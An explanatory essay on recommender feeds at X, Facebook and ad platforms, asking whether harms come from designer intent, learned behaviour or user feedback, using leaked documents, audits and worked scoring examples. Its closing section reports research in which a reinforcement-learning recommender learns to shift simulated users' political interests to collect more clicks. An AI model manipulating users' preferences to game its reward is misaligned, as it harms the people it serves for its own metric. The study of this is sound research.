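# Attributing Recommender Harms to Designer Intent, Learned Behaviour or User Feedback

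## How a ranked feed works and where its harms can come from

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, usually by predicting how the user will react to each. Amazon launched the first widely known one in the late 1990s to suggest purchases, and Netflix followed in 2000. Social media companies mostly adopted them in the 2010s. Twitter, now called X, introduced a ranked feed in 2016. Until then, its users saw posts and reposts from the accounts they followed in roughly newest-first order.

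Critics blame ranked feeds for spreading hostile, slanted or addictive material, but they disagree about the cause. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan compares two popular explanations, that people on Twitter are too negative and that Twitter's algorithm rewards negativity. Narayanan rejects the choice between them, arguing that most such effects arise from design and behaviour together and that researchers are not close to tracing the loops between the two. That may well be right, but anyone who wants to repair a feed, or to hold somebody to account for it, still has to know which part caused which effect.

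### From candidate posts to a feed

Platforms differ much less in the details of ranking than one might expect. The documentation for X's published ranking code (X, 2026) lists the steps in order, and these steps describe most large feeds well enough.

When a user opens X, the system fetches her recent activity and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts, some of them recent posts from accounts she follows and others from strangers. To find the strangers' posts, X uses a model that turns the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and picks the posts whose numbers best match hers. This step has to be fast, so it is crude. Narayanan estimates that gathering candidates typically yields a few hundred posts, few enough for a slower and better model to rank. A first round of filters removes duplicates, old posts, posts she has already seen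 and posts from accounts she has blocked.

The ranking model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each remaining post in each of several ways. In May 2026 X listed fifteen such reactions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering over the post, blocking its author and reporting it. In Narayanan's summary, the model bases its estimates on what similar users did when they saw similar posts. Users count as similar mainly if they have reacted to the same posts, and posts count as similar mainly if the same users have reacted to them.

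A simple sum turns the estimates into a single number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability)

A ranking weight sets how much one predicted reaction counts towards a post's score. Likes and replies have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. According to the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a reply counted ten times as much as a like in the weights that X published in August 2026. Each weight is multiplied by the probability that this particular user will react in that way, and the results are added together. The number of likes a post already has does not enter the sum.

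X then lowers the score of a second or third post by the same author, so that one person does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. The system sorts the posts, keeps the top ones, filters out deleted posts, spam and gore, and shows the user the rest.

Then the system logs how she responds to every post it shows her, including the ones she scrolls past. Narayanan estimates that an hour a day on TikTok for four years produces more than half a million of these records for one person. The company trains later versions of the model on these logs, which creates a feedback loop in which recommendations change behaviour and the changed behaviour trains later recommendations. The loop also affects people who write posts. Narayanan cites research in which American politicians became less civil on Twitter because uncivil posts drew more attention.

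### Three sources of harm

The designer, meaning the company, its owner and its staff, sets the system's objective, weights, rules and safeguards. *Designer intent* is what the designer aimed at, or knew would follow and accepted. Facebook's 2018 formula is a clear example. The company said it wanted more posts from friends and family and fewer from media and brands, and the formula adjusted each score by how close the user was to the poster. A model trained on engagement (measured activity such as likes, replies, shares and viewing time) could have learned how much each user liked hearing from friends. In Narayanan's reading, the engineers wrote the preference in by hand because they wanted it to hold even where it reduced engagement somewhat in the short term.

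*Learned behaviour* is a pattern in the system's output that nobody programmed and that came from fitting data to an objective. Some years ago, many Netflix users complained that the company seemed to match film thumbnails to their race. Black users, for instance, saw a thumbnail with two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan points out that both sides could be right, because viewing histories contain enough information about race for a model to learn something like the category without anyone intending it.

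*User feedback* is the clicks, replies, follows, ratings and watch time that the system learns from. It records what people did, which may differ from what they would ask for. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users, who were more likely to engage with posts they disagreed with than with posts they found palatable.

Designer intent, learned behaviour and user feedback are not fully separate. In *Counterfactual Metrics for Auditing Black-Box Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, Akpinar, Liu and colleagues (2022) write a recommendation as A(D, τ), where A is the algorithm, D is the data that trained it and τ (tau) is the user's own information. A includes the designer's choices, while D and τ include user feedback. Learned behaviour has no separate symbol because it results from applying the algorithm to the data. In causal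 terms it is a mediator, a step between a cause and its effect. It is still worth naming because the designer may not know it exists, and engineers can sometimes change it without changing the weights or the users.

The notation also shows why a bad-looking feed proves little by itself. Akpinar and colleagues imagine an Instagram user whose feed is very narrow because she watches only dog videos, even when the app suggests other things. An auditor who looked only at the feed might wrongly blame the algorithm.

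### The causal vocabulary

Saying that something caused a harm involves a claim about a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened had one thing been different. For example, suppose the same user had opened the feed on the same morning with the same posts available, but the ranking had put a lower weight on replies. If the harm would not have occurred, the reply weight was a cause of it. Nobody can observe a counterfactual directly, but an auditor with access to the system can approximate one by feeding it altered training data or an altered user history and recording what it recommends instead.

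Following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns*, distinguish counterfactual claims from two weaker kinds. An association is a claim that two things occur together, such as replying a lot and having an angry feed. An intervention is a claim about what happens when someone changes one thing, such as cutting the reply weight next week, and lets the rest of the system keep running. A counterfactual is a claim about one actual past case with everything else about that case held fixed, so it is the hardest to establish. Sharma and colleagues also ask auditors to state exactly what they are changing, because changing the recommendations, other users' data or the user's own reactions answers a different question in each case.

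Associations mislead mostly because of confounders. A *confounder* is a common cause of two things that makes them look causally linked. Suppose users of a ranked feed are angrier than users of a newest-first feed. The ranking may have made them angry. But people who enjoy quarrels may be more likely to choose the ranked feed, in which case the two groups would differ even if ranking had no effect.

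*Random assignment* deals with this by choosing at random who gets which feed. With enough people, those who like quarrels end up in both groups in about equal numbers, and any difference too large for chance must come from the feed. Akpinar and colleagues write Y^w for the recommendation a user would get under treatment w. If the assignment is independent of Y^w, the recommendations observed among users who received w represent what all users would have seen under w. Platforms routinely run such trials, called A/B tests. The method gives an average over a group, from which little can be inferred about any one member. It also assumes that users do not affect one another, which fails for harms that reach both groups alike, such as damage to elections.

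### One angry post with three causes

In an invented example, a designer sets the like weight at 1 and the reply weight at 5, and the system ignores all other reactions. Two posts compete for the top of the feed of a user, Ines. Post A is calm, and the model estimates a 0.10 chance that she will like it and a 0.01 chance that she will reply. Post B is angry, and the model estimates a 0.06 chance that she will like it and a 0.04 chance that she will reply.

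Post A: (1 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.01) = 0.15

Post B: (1 × 0.06) + (5 × 0.04) = 0.26

Post B ranks first by a wide margin. The 0.04 is too high for Ines, who replies to posts like B about one time in a hundred. The model learned that figure from other users whose histories resemble hers. The cases below change one thing at a time.

| What changes | Score of A | Score of B | Top post |
|---|---|---|---|
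| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.26 | B |
| The designer sets the reply weight to 1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | A |
| The model uses Ines's own reply rate, 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.11 | A |
| Other users reply to posts like B at a rate of 0.01, and the model learns from that | 0.15 | 0.11 | A |

Three things therefore caused the angry post to come first: the designer's weight, the model's reliance on similar users, and those users' replies. All three pass the counterfactual test because they lie along one path, and breaking it at any point moves B to second place. The model used other people's replies to make an estimate about Ines, and the weight multiplied that estimate. Since each change on its own removes the entire effect, dividing the effect among the causes requires a rule beyond what the table shows.

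The size of the change also matters. With the current estimates, B ranks first at any reply weight above about 1.33. An engineer who tested a cut from 5 to 2 would find that B still ranked first, scoring 0.14 to 0.12, and might wrongly conclude from a sound test that the weight had nothing to do with B's rank.

The second answer partly overlaps with the first, because engineers chose a model that uses data from similar users. They had a decent reason, since one person's record is weak evidence about rare reactions. If Ines had seen a hundred angry posts and replied once, her true rate would still be uncertain, because someone with a true rate of 0.04 would reply once or not at all about nine times in a hundred. But nobody chose the figure of 0.04, and quite possibly nobody at the company ever saw it.

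### Why the choice of cause matters

Each of the three answers calls for a different repair, with different side effects. Changing the weight is the quickest because the weight is applied after the model makes its predictions, so the model needs no retraining. But it affects every post on the platform. Suppose a friend of Ines asks for advice, and the model gives the post a like probability of 0.02 and a reply probability of 0.08. At a reply weight of 5, the post scores 0.42 and ranks above both A and B. At a weight of 1, it scores 0.10 and falls below A, so a change meant to demote angry posts has also demoted a friendly one.

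Facebook faced this difficulty in practice. Its 2018 formula weighted a reshare thirty times as heavily as a like, and in 2019 the company found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. In 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5 but left the weight on comments high. Narayanan, drawing on internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, suspects that the cut shifted the advantage to posts that provoke comments, as divisive posts reliably do. The documents made public so far are not enough to determine whether this happened.

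Changing the model would avoid demoting the friend's post and would help Ines by giving more weight to her own habits. It would not help a user who does reply to four in a hundred angry posts, because B would still top that user's feed. A platform cannot set how often other users reply, but it can choose which of their replies go into the training data, and that choice is also a design decision.

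Blame is divided differently, because it depends on what people knew and could have done. If the staff picked the 5 to encourage conversation and had no idea that it would favour angry posts, they caused B's rise without intending it. If they had seen test results that showed the effect and kept the 5 anyway, they knowingly accepted it, which counts as designer intent. Nobody picked the 0.04, so blame for its effect depends on whether the company should have looked for it. Most of the users who replied to posts like B were just arguing with a stranger. They had no way of knowing that their replies would put the next angry post at the top of Ines's feed.

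## What counts as the designer's intent

Most real disputes about intent fall somewhere between a designer choosing a weight with no idea it would cause harm and choosing it knowing that it would. Words like "deliberate" and "a bug" settle less in these disputes than they seem to.

### Five grades

Suppose a reply weight of 5 puts angry posts at the top of people's feeds. The designer may have *aimed* at this, perhaps because angry users stay longer. The designer may have *known* it would happen and gone ahead for another reason, such as to encourage conversation. Or the designer may only have *suspected* it, because an engineer raised the possibility and nobody tested it. A designer that had the data to answer an obvious question but never asked it *failed to look*. A designer that meant to type 0.5 but typed 5 made an *error*.

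Only aiming at a harm or knowing about it counts as designer intent. Suspicion is hard to classify because it becomes closer to knowledge as it gets stronger, and courts draw the line between them differently. But if a company runs A/B tests every day and leaves a suspicion unchecked for years, its failure to check starts to look deliberate.

Whether a designer intended an effect is a separate question from how they produced it. A hand-written rule specifies its target, as in "multiply this account's scores by ten". An objective specifies only something to maximise, such as replies, and the model learns which posts produce them. Intent is easier to infer from a rule, but a designer can use an objective for the same purpose. A designer who knows that quarrels produce replies, for example, can get more quarrels on purpose by raising the reply weight.

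It also matters when the company learned of the effect. A company may choose a weight innocently, learn two years later what it does, and leave it in place. The original choice is still innocent, but from then on the company is knowingly accepting the effect, provided it could have changed the weight. Accepting it isn't necessarily wrong, because the company may have a decent reason. For example, cutting the reply weight would also have demoted the friend who asked Ines for advice.

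### Two firms with the same code

Two hypothetical firms, Alder and Birch, run recommenders with identical code, weights and training data. Their users see the same feeds and suffer the same harm. Alder's managers have read an internal study that found the reply weight pushes angry posts up, but Birch has no such study.

No test of the two feeds could tell the firms apart. Cutting the reply weight would have the same effect at each firm, so the weight is equally a cause of the harm at both. But Alder has a study and knowingly accepts the harm, while Birch's grade depends on why it has no study. If a junior engineer wrote a worried message and got no answer, the grade is suspicion. If the question never came up, it is failing to look. If Alder's study leaked and Birch's managers read it, Birch's grade would change to knowledge even if its code stayed the same.

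So intent is a fact about the organisation's history, and an auditor who studies only the software will miss it. But if knowing about a harm is worse than not knowing, Birch has a reason never to commission the study, and Alder has a reason to regret commissioning one. This is the main argument for treating a failure to investigate as a fault in itself, at least where a study would have been cheap.

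### Facebook's emoji

Facebook is the closest real case to Alder, because Frances Haugen's leak included the staff's own arguments. In January 2018 Mosseri, the head of its News Feed, announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* that ranking would favour posts that start conversations between people who care about each other. *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article for CNN, describes internal documents that add a commercial motive. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and the company wanted to reverse the decline quickly. Both accounts can be true, and neither involves wanting people to be angry.

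The clearest evidence concerns a smaller part of the formula, the weight given to emoji reactions. In *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Washington Post, 2021), Merrill and Oremus reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. Facebook reasoned that picking an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and so signals a stronger response. A staff member warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied, "It's possible."

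| Period | Value of an angry reaction, in likes | What the company had learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | Staff soon suspected a problem |
| 2018 | 4 | The head of BuzzFeed complained that divisive posts were going viral |
| 2019 | 4 | Data scientists linked angry reactions to misinformation and toxic posts |
| 2020, first cut | 1.5 | Research found that users disliked getting angry reactions on their posts |
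| September 2020 | 0 | After this cut, users saw less misinformation and were just as active |

The BuzzFeed complaint comes from a Wall Street Journal investigation (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) that is in the record of a House committee. In autumn 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official about a BuzzFeed post on things that almost all white people are guilty of saying. The post had drawn 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race, while its posts on animals and self-care struggled, which Peretti blamed on the new formula.

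On this evidence, Facebook's grade changed over time. In 2017 the company was aiming for engagement and at most suspected the harm. By 2019 it had found the harm itself. In July 2019 staff began circulating a proposal to cut several emoji to the weight of a like or to zero, but managers stopped the worldwide version at the last minute. Staff raised the idea again later that year, and the weights again did not change. From the 2019 finding until the cuts of 2020, Facebook left a known effect in place.

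Some critics thought the Post's story unfair. Reason (2021) pointed out that the "love" emoji got the same extra weight as "angry" and that people used it far more, about 11 billion times a week against 429 million. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* likewise called the result an unintended consequence of a weight that covered all five new emoji. This is a good argument that Facebook did not set out to promote anger, but it is weaker evidence that the weight was harmless. The formula scores each post separately, so a post that attracts mostly "angry" reactions gains from the weight however many "love" reactions other posts get. The argument also does not excuse the delay after 2019, when staff had proposed treating the emoji differently.

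The managers had a reason for refusing. An employee later wrote that caution had won "by not trying to distinguish different reaction types and hence different emotions". Another had argued that angry posts might be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. A company that ranks posts from around the world might well hesitate to give one emotion less weight. But this is a reason for accepting a known effect, so it affects how much the managers are to blame without changing the grade.

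The same documents contain an example of error. When Facebook's system classified a post as harmful, it could cut the post's score in half. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion. A post with a score that high stayed at the top of the feed even after the cut. The designer had intended to demote such posts, but anyone who inferred intent from the feed alone would have concluded that the designer wanted to promote them.

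Facebook's public defence did not fully address the internal memos. The trade body News Media Alliance quotes the company's spokesman Andy Stone as replying that its ranking changes were not to blame for divisions that had been growing for decades. That may be true, but the memos were about what the formula did to posts on Facebook, and a company can know about those effects without having caused the divisions in American politics.

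### The reported boost to the owner's posts

Facebook's formula mostly named kinds of reaction, but in February 2023 journalists reported that Twitter had a rule for one named person. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which drew on interviews and internal documents, reported that Musk was angry that President Biden's post about the Super Bowl had reached about 29 million views and his own only 9.1 million. Musk's deputies told engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix the problem, and about 80 people worked on it overnight. By Monday afternoon, Musk's posts skipped the usual filters, including the one that stops a single account from flooding the feed, and had their scores multiplied by 1,000. A post with a raw score of 0.0003 would then outrank the angry post that scored 0.26 in Ines's feed. Platformer added that the engineers later lowered the factor.

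If this account is right, the case is a very clear example of aim, because Musk wanted more people to see these posts and engineers wrote a rule to make that happen. Whether this was aiming at a *harm* depends on whether one thinks the extra reach was harmful in itself.

Musk called Platformer's story bogus and blamed a disgruntled employee. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk said likes and views over six months showed no unusual boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary posts. Platformer's reporters stood by their work. Both sides therefore agreed that something odd had happened, but Platformer alleged that it was deliberate, while Musk said it was an error.

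Outside data support the effect better than the motive. Milli and colleagues, who happened to be recording real users' feeds that month, found in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) that Twitter's ranking amplified Musk's account far more than any other. But Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues note in their reanalysis of the same feeds, *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), that Musk's was also the account that the most participants followed. A model optimised for engagement might have favoured such an account without a special rule. A better test would compare Musk with other people who reply a lot, because a bug in the handling of replies should have amplified them too, while a rule written for one account would not. Without that comparison, the case for intent rests mainly on Platformer's sources. They described the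 rule in detail and had documents, which seems stronger evidence than a denial from the person with most to lose.

### The break in July 2024

The next allegation against Musk was based on public data rather than inside sources. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) collected engagement figures for Musk and other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024, then added up how far each new figure departed from the long-run average. Ordinary ups and downs cancel out in this total, but a lasting shift makes it climb, and the start of the climb marks when the shift began. For Musk, this was around July 13, the day a gunman tried to kill Donald Trump and Musk endorsed Trump for president.

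| Change after the break | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

The researchers then used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the comparison accounts' change from Musk's. *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* (Iyer, 2024), a summary of the study, reports that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million views beyond the rise that the other accounts shared. The evidence for a party slant was weaker, since Republican accounts gained some extra views over Democratic ones but their reposts did not differ significantly.

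The subtraction removes anything that raised all the accounts alike, such as general excitement about the election, but not the effect of the endorsement, which was specific to Musk. The owner of a social network had just backed a candidate on the day of an assassination attempt, so people had good reason to look at his posts. The percentage rise in views was about 2.4 times as large for Musk as for the other accounts, but for likes the ratio was only about 1.4. We would expect this pattern if X had started pushing Musk's posts at people who did not much care for them, but also if the news had drawn curious visitors. Graham and Andrejevic say that nobody outside the company can be sure.

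A dated change is much better evidence of intent when the company has announced it. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 399 policy announcements by Facebook and its parent Meta and looked for breaks in how users reacted to 40 news organisations. Between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell by 78%, while reactions to 21 non-news pages rose. Meta had said that it was reducing political and civic content, so the researchers did not have to infer its aim from the data. They used the data to measure the effect, and the rise on non-news pages gave some assurance that people were not just losing interest in Facebook. Graham and Andrejevic found a broadly similar break but had no announcement to match it with.

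### Labels in the 2023 code

Publishing a recommender's code ought to help show what its designer intended. Twitter published much of its ranking code on March 31, 2023, and readers quickly found labels that marked whether a post's author was Elon Musk, a Democrat, a Republican or a "power user". Musk claimed he had not known about the labels and said they should not be there.

Experts disagree about what the labels were for. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research takes them as direct evidence of a preference for Musk's posts and of measurements that favoured Republicans. Efstratiou and colleagues think Twitter probably used them for testing and monitoring.

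The details suggest that the code was for monitoring. Sourcegraph's *Liveblog* (2023) copied out the line of code on the day, and it checks the author against a variable called DDGStatsElonFeature. According to Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* (2023), DDG stands for Duck Duck Goose, Twitter's system for running experiments. *Twitter posts the code it claims determines which tweets people see* (2023) reports that a Twitter engineer said at the time that the party labels were for metrics. When the company deleted the lines shortly afterwards, it described them in a note as code for counting how often users saw posts from particular groups, which does not raise anybody's score.

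Still, a counter can affect the feed indirectly. Messing points out that Twitter had used this system to decide which new features to launch. Suppose managers reject any change that reduces one party's views more than the other's. If one party's accounts share more misinformation, the managers will reject a filter that works well against misinformation. The preference would then be in the managers' launch decisions and not in the ranking code.

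The labels are also evidence of what the company knew, a point often overlooked in the argument over preferences. A company that counts how often its system serves Musk's posts is in a good position to know when a change increases that number, so it cannot easily claim that it didn't check.

Twitter's 2023 code did contain a hand-written preference for paying subscribers, unrelated to political party. It multiplied subscribers' scores by four for people who followed them and by two for people who did not. Narayanan warns in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* that this does not mean two or four times the audience, because the effect on reach depends on which posts compete and how users respond. Even an explicit rule is therefore stronger evidence of what the designer was trying to do than of what the rule achieved.

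### What the 2026 code leaves out

In January 2026 X released new code. According to xAI's public repository, *x-algorithm*, the company has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A hand-engineered feature is an input that engineers define, such as whether a post has a picture. A single large model has replaced hundreds of these features. It uses the user's history to predict how the user will react.

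The claim is narrower than it sounds, because the system still includes engineers' design choices. Engineers chose which reactions the model predicts and which of them count against a post, and they wrote the filters, the penalty for several posts by one author and the adjustment for strangers' posts. A later version of the description repeats the claim but also lists added sources for advertisements and suggested accounts. The developer Aras found in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed* that the system also places some items into the feed after ranking.

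PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, found that the January release lacked the ranking weights, the trained model and the training data. X released more code in May and published ranking weights in August. The model and training data are harder to release. Narayanan argued in 2023 that Twitter could not release its models or the data behind them without violating users' privacy, because both derive from records of what individuals did.

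Those two are also the most likely sources of a slant. The published code is essentially a set of instructions for learning from data, and it can be even-handed when the data are not. Suppose two parties each publish 100 posts. Thirty of the first party's posts and twenty of the second's are angry, and the rest are calm. If every angry post gets the score of 0.26 from Ines's feed and every calm one gets 0.15, angry posts take all of the top fifty places. The first party gets thirty of those places, or 60%, though it wrote only half of the posts. The word "party" appears nowhere in the code, so reading it would not reveal the slant. Narayanan makes the general point that two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on different data.

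Wiedemann believes that X's model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform and that populist and right-wing accounts supply a lot of it, so Musk no longer needs to tell programmers to favour them. This mechanism is plausible, but the code can neither confirm it nor rule it out. Even if the model were slanted, that would not establish that Musk wanted it to be.

Leaving something out of the objective raises the same difficulty. In a second report, PPC Land argued that X's model doesn't predict clicks on outside links, so posts that send readers elsewhere score lower and rank lower, although nobody wrote a penalty for links. X has an obvious commercial interest in keeping people on its platform. Its engineers may have left out these clicks for that reason, or noticed the effect afterwards and let it stand, or never thought about it, and the code would look the same in all three cases.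 The evidence that could distinguish these cases is the kind Haugen took from Facebook, namely messages, test results and the dates on which people read them.

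## Behaviour the ranking system learns

A ranking model can push up angry posts or hold down posts with links without any engineer deciding that it should. Companies would like to rank posts by their value to the user, but nobody can measure that directly, so they train the model to predict engagement. Engagement is then a *stand-in objective*, a measurable quantity that the system maximises in place of the one its designers care about.

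In training, the model learns any pattern that improves its predictions, even if it is unrelated to a post's worth. It may learn that angry posts draw replies, or learn a category that nobody gave it, as Netflix's model may have done with race.

Advertising is a good place to study this from outside a company, because anyone can buy an ad, choose who is eligible to see it and get a report on who saw it. If an advertiser includes both men and women and the ad reaches mostly men, something after the advertiser's choice of audience caused the difference.

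### Even-handed ads, uneven audiences

Each time Facebook has a free ad slot, it runs an automatic auction among the ads the user is eligible to see. According to the company, as quoted in *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019), the ad with the highest "total value" wins. This value combines the advertiser's bid, the estimated rate at which people act on the ad, and the ad's quality and relevance.

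This can skew who sees an ad in two ways, as an invented example shows. An employer offers $1 per click for a job ad and targets men and women equally. The model predicts that 2.0% of men and 1.6% of women will click, so showing the ad is worth 2.0 cents for a man and 1.6 cents for a woman. If rival ads are worth 1.8 cents, the job ad wins every auction for men and none for women. Now suppose the model predicts 2.0% for everybody, but shops will pay extra to reach women, so rival ads are worth 1.8 cents for men and 2.2 cents for women. Again only men see the job ad, although the model has learned no difference between men and women. The split is less stark in real auctions because rival offers vary, but a small difference in predictions or prices can still cause a large difference in who sees the ad.

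In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) ran a Facebook ad for careers in science, technology, engineering and maths in 191 countries, open to all adults. The men who saw it outnumbered the women by more than 20%, a skew they attribute to price. Women who saw the ad clicked more often than men, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%, which counts against the explanation that the system had learned to stop showing it to women because they clicked less. Women were also at least as active on Facebook as men, and the gap in reach was not reliably larger in countries where fewer women had jobs or schooling.

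The remaining explanation was price. Facebook advised advertisers to bid about five cents more on average to reach women than men, and women aged 25 to 44 were especially expensive to reach. One possible reason is that women were more valuable customers. In an online retailer's records, women who clicked on its ads were more likely than men to add something to their baskets. Lambrecht and Tucker could not observe the auction directly, and they call their explanation "suggestive rather than conclusive".

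Ali and colleagues ran identical ads, varying only the daily budget from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones, as one would expect if advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions for users who are more expensive to reach.

This kind of skew is hard to classify as designer intent, learned behaviour or user feedback. Nobody at Facebook programmed it, and women did not cause it by ignoring the ad. Other advertisers set the prices, and Facebook contributed by selling job ads through the same auction as ads for toothbrush holders. Lambrecht and Tucker point out that publishing the code would not have helped much, because readers would have found only a system for keeping advertisers' costs down.

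### What the pictures showed

Ali and colleagues also found differences in who saw an ad that price does not explain. They ran their other ads in batches with the same budget, target audience and timing, so the ads in each batch faced the same competition. Even so, a bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was over 75% male, and a cosmetics ad reached one that was over 90% female. The picture affected who saw an ad far more than the headline or text did. When the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures about six and a half hours into a run, the proportions of men and women reversed within an hour.

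To test whether the system was following a few early viewers who clicked along stereotyped lines, Ali and colleagues made pictures almost completely transparent. People saw a white square, but software could still read the picture in the file. With all US adults eligible, invisible pictures of stereotypically masculine subjects went to audiences that were about 60% male, compared with about 45% for stereotypically feminine subjects. Since viewers could not see the pictures, the difference almost certainly came from Facebook's automatic reading of them. The system presumably learned what such pictures predict from earlier users' reactions to other ads, though the researchers could not see how Facebook had built it.

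The researchers then advertised real job openings. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber job ads, 85% female for supermarket cashier ads, and 75% Black for taxi job ads. Facebook doesn't report race, so the team used North Carolina voter records to build an audience in which a person's location indicated race. Among the housing ads, the estimated white share of the audience ranged from 27% for luxury rentals to 49% for cheap houses for sale. Ali and colleagues caution that these figures describe their own ads and may not hold for all ads for lumberjacks.

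### Two jobs with the same requirements

Facebook might answer that men see more lumber ads because more men are qualified for the work. US law lets employers prefer applicants with genuine qualifications for a job, so this would be a serious defence. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested it in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that need the same skills at companies with very different workforces. One pair was for delivery drivers at Domino's, where 98% of drivers were men, and Instacart, where more than half were women. Both ads in a pair ran at the same time and targeted the same people. If the platform considered only qualifications, women should have made up about the same share of the people who saw each ad.

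| Job | Employers (more men, more women) | Facebook, optimising for applications | Facebook, optimising for reach | LinkedIn, optimising for applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's, Instacart | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer | Nvidia, Netflix | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive, Reeds Jewelers | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The table shows how many runs had a larger difference between the two audiences than chance would explain. Facebook's delivery tended to reproduce the gender skew of the existing workforces, and relatively more women saw the Instacart and Netflix ads. Differences in qualifications cannot explain this, so the system probably learned from data in which men and women already responded differently to these employers.

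The columns for Facebook also help to separate the platform's part in the skew from the advertiser's. When an advertiser asks for applications, the system looks for people who are likely to respond, and the platform can say that it only did what the advertiser asked. Under the reach setting, the advertiser wants as many people as possible to see the ad, and Imana and colleagues argue that any skew is then the platform's responsibility. The gaps shrank under this setting but mostly remained, so the advertiser's choice may have added to a skew that Facebook's system produced anyway.

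LinkedIn's one positive run barely crossed the threshold. The researchers had to infer gender on LinkedIn from users' counties, and the platform hid the county for roughly a third or more of the views in the runs they checked, so they could have missed a small skew. Still, the contrast suggests a platform can select people likely to respond to a job ad without reproducing the workforce's gender split as much as Facebook did.

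### A system that gains by changing its users

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Besides adapting to users' existing habits, a recommender trained this way can raise its score by changing users so that they become easier to please. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this *user tampering*. The same worry applies to language models trained on users' approval.

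Kasirzadeh and Evans describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choices in which each choice affects the situation for the next. It has five parts:

- S, the states. A state records how recent recommendations went, for example how often users clicked on each topic in the last hour.
- A, the actions, which are the items the system can recommend.
- T, the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action.
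- R, the reward, usually clicks or likes.
- γ (gamma), the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

The model leaves out something important about the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice likes politics, while Bob's friends were in the photos. The system has identical records for them, yet Alice is likelier to click on an article about federal politics. The researchers therefore add a variable θ (theta) for the user's actual interests, which the system never observes. A recommendation at time t can now lead to reward along two paths:

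Through the record of clicks: A(t) → S(t+1) → R(t)

Through the user's interests: A(t) → θ(t+1) → S(t+2) → R(t+1)

Designers want the ranking system to get clicks by recommending things a user already likes. But the system can also get clicks by changing what the user likes, because today's recommendations can shift their interests and so affect whether they click tomorrow. An ordinary reward function doesn't distinguish between clicks gained in these two ways.

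Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering *learnable* if the system could raise its expected reward by influencing θ. A system *exploits* tampering if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations did not change people's interests. The second definition is a counterfactual about training, so it is very hard to check on a live platform.

The researchers tested the idea on simulated users. The system made 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user started with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 0.1 chance for each of the other two kinds. The researchers drew on studies of polarisation to make partisan users more likely to click on posts from their own side whenever they saw posts from the other, up to a probability of 0.75.

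A rough calculation shows why a long-horizon system could learn this strategy. Thirty left-wing posts would get about 12 clicks from the strong-left user. Suppose that showing her eight right-wing posts first is enough to raise her click rate for left-wing posts to 0.75. Those eight would get only 0.8 clicks, but the 22 left-wing posts that follow would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. A system that counted only the next click would never show her the right-wing posts, since she is less likely to click on them than on left-wing posts.

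Kasirzadeh and Evans used Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. The system learned a strategy that nobody had programmed. With a left-wing user, it spent roughly the first quarter of each session identifying her political side, then showed her mostly right-wing posts until halfway through, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarise, mostly got what they already liked.

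The researchers had, however, programmed the simulated users to have the weakness that the strategy used. The simulation shows that a standard learning method can find and use such a weakness if users have one, but not whether real users do. A much cruder policy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the best source, earned similar rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept arriving at the manipulative policy anyway. The similar rewards also suggest that a system can avoid manipulation without losing much reward, at least in this toy simulation.

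### Penalising the shift

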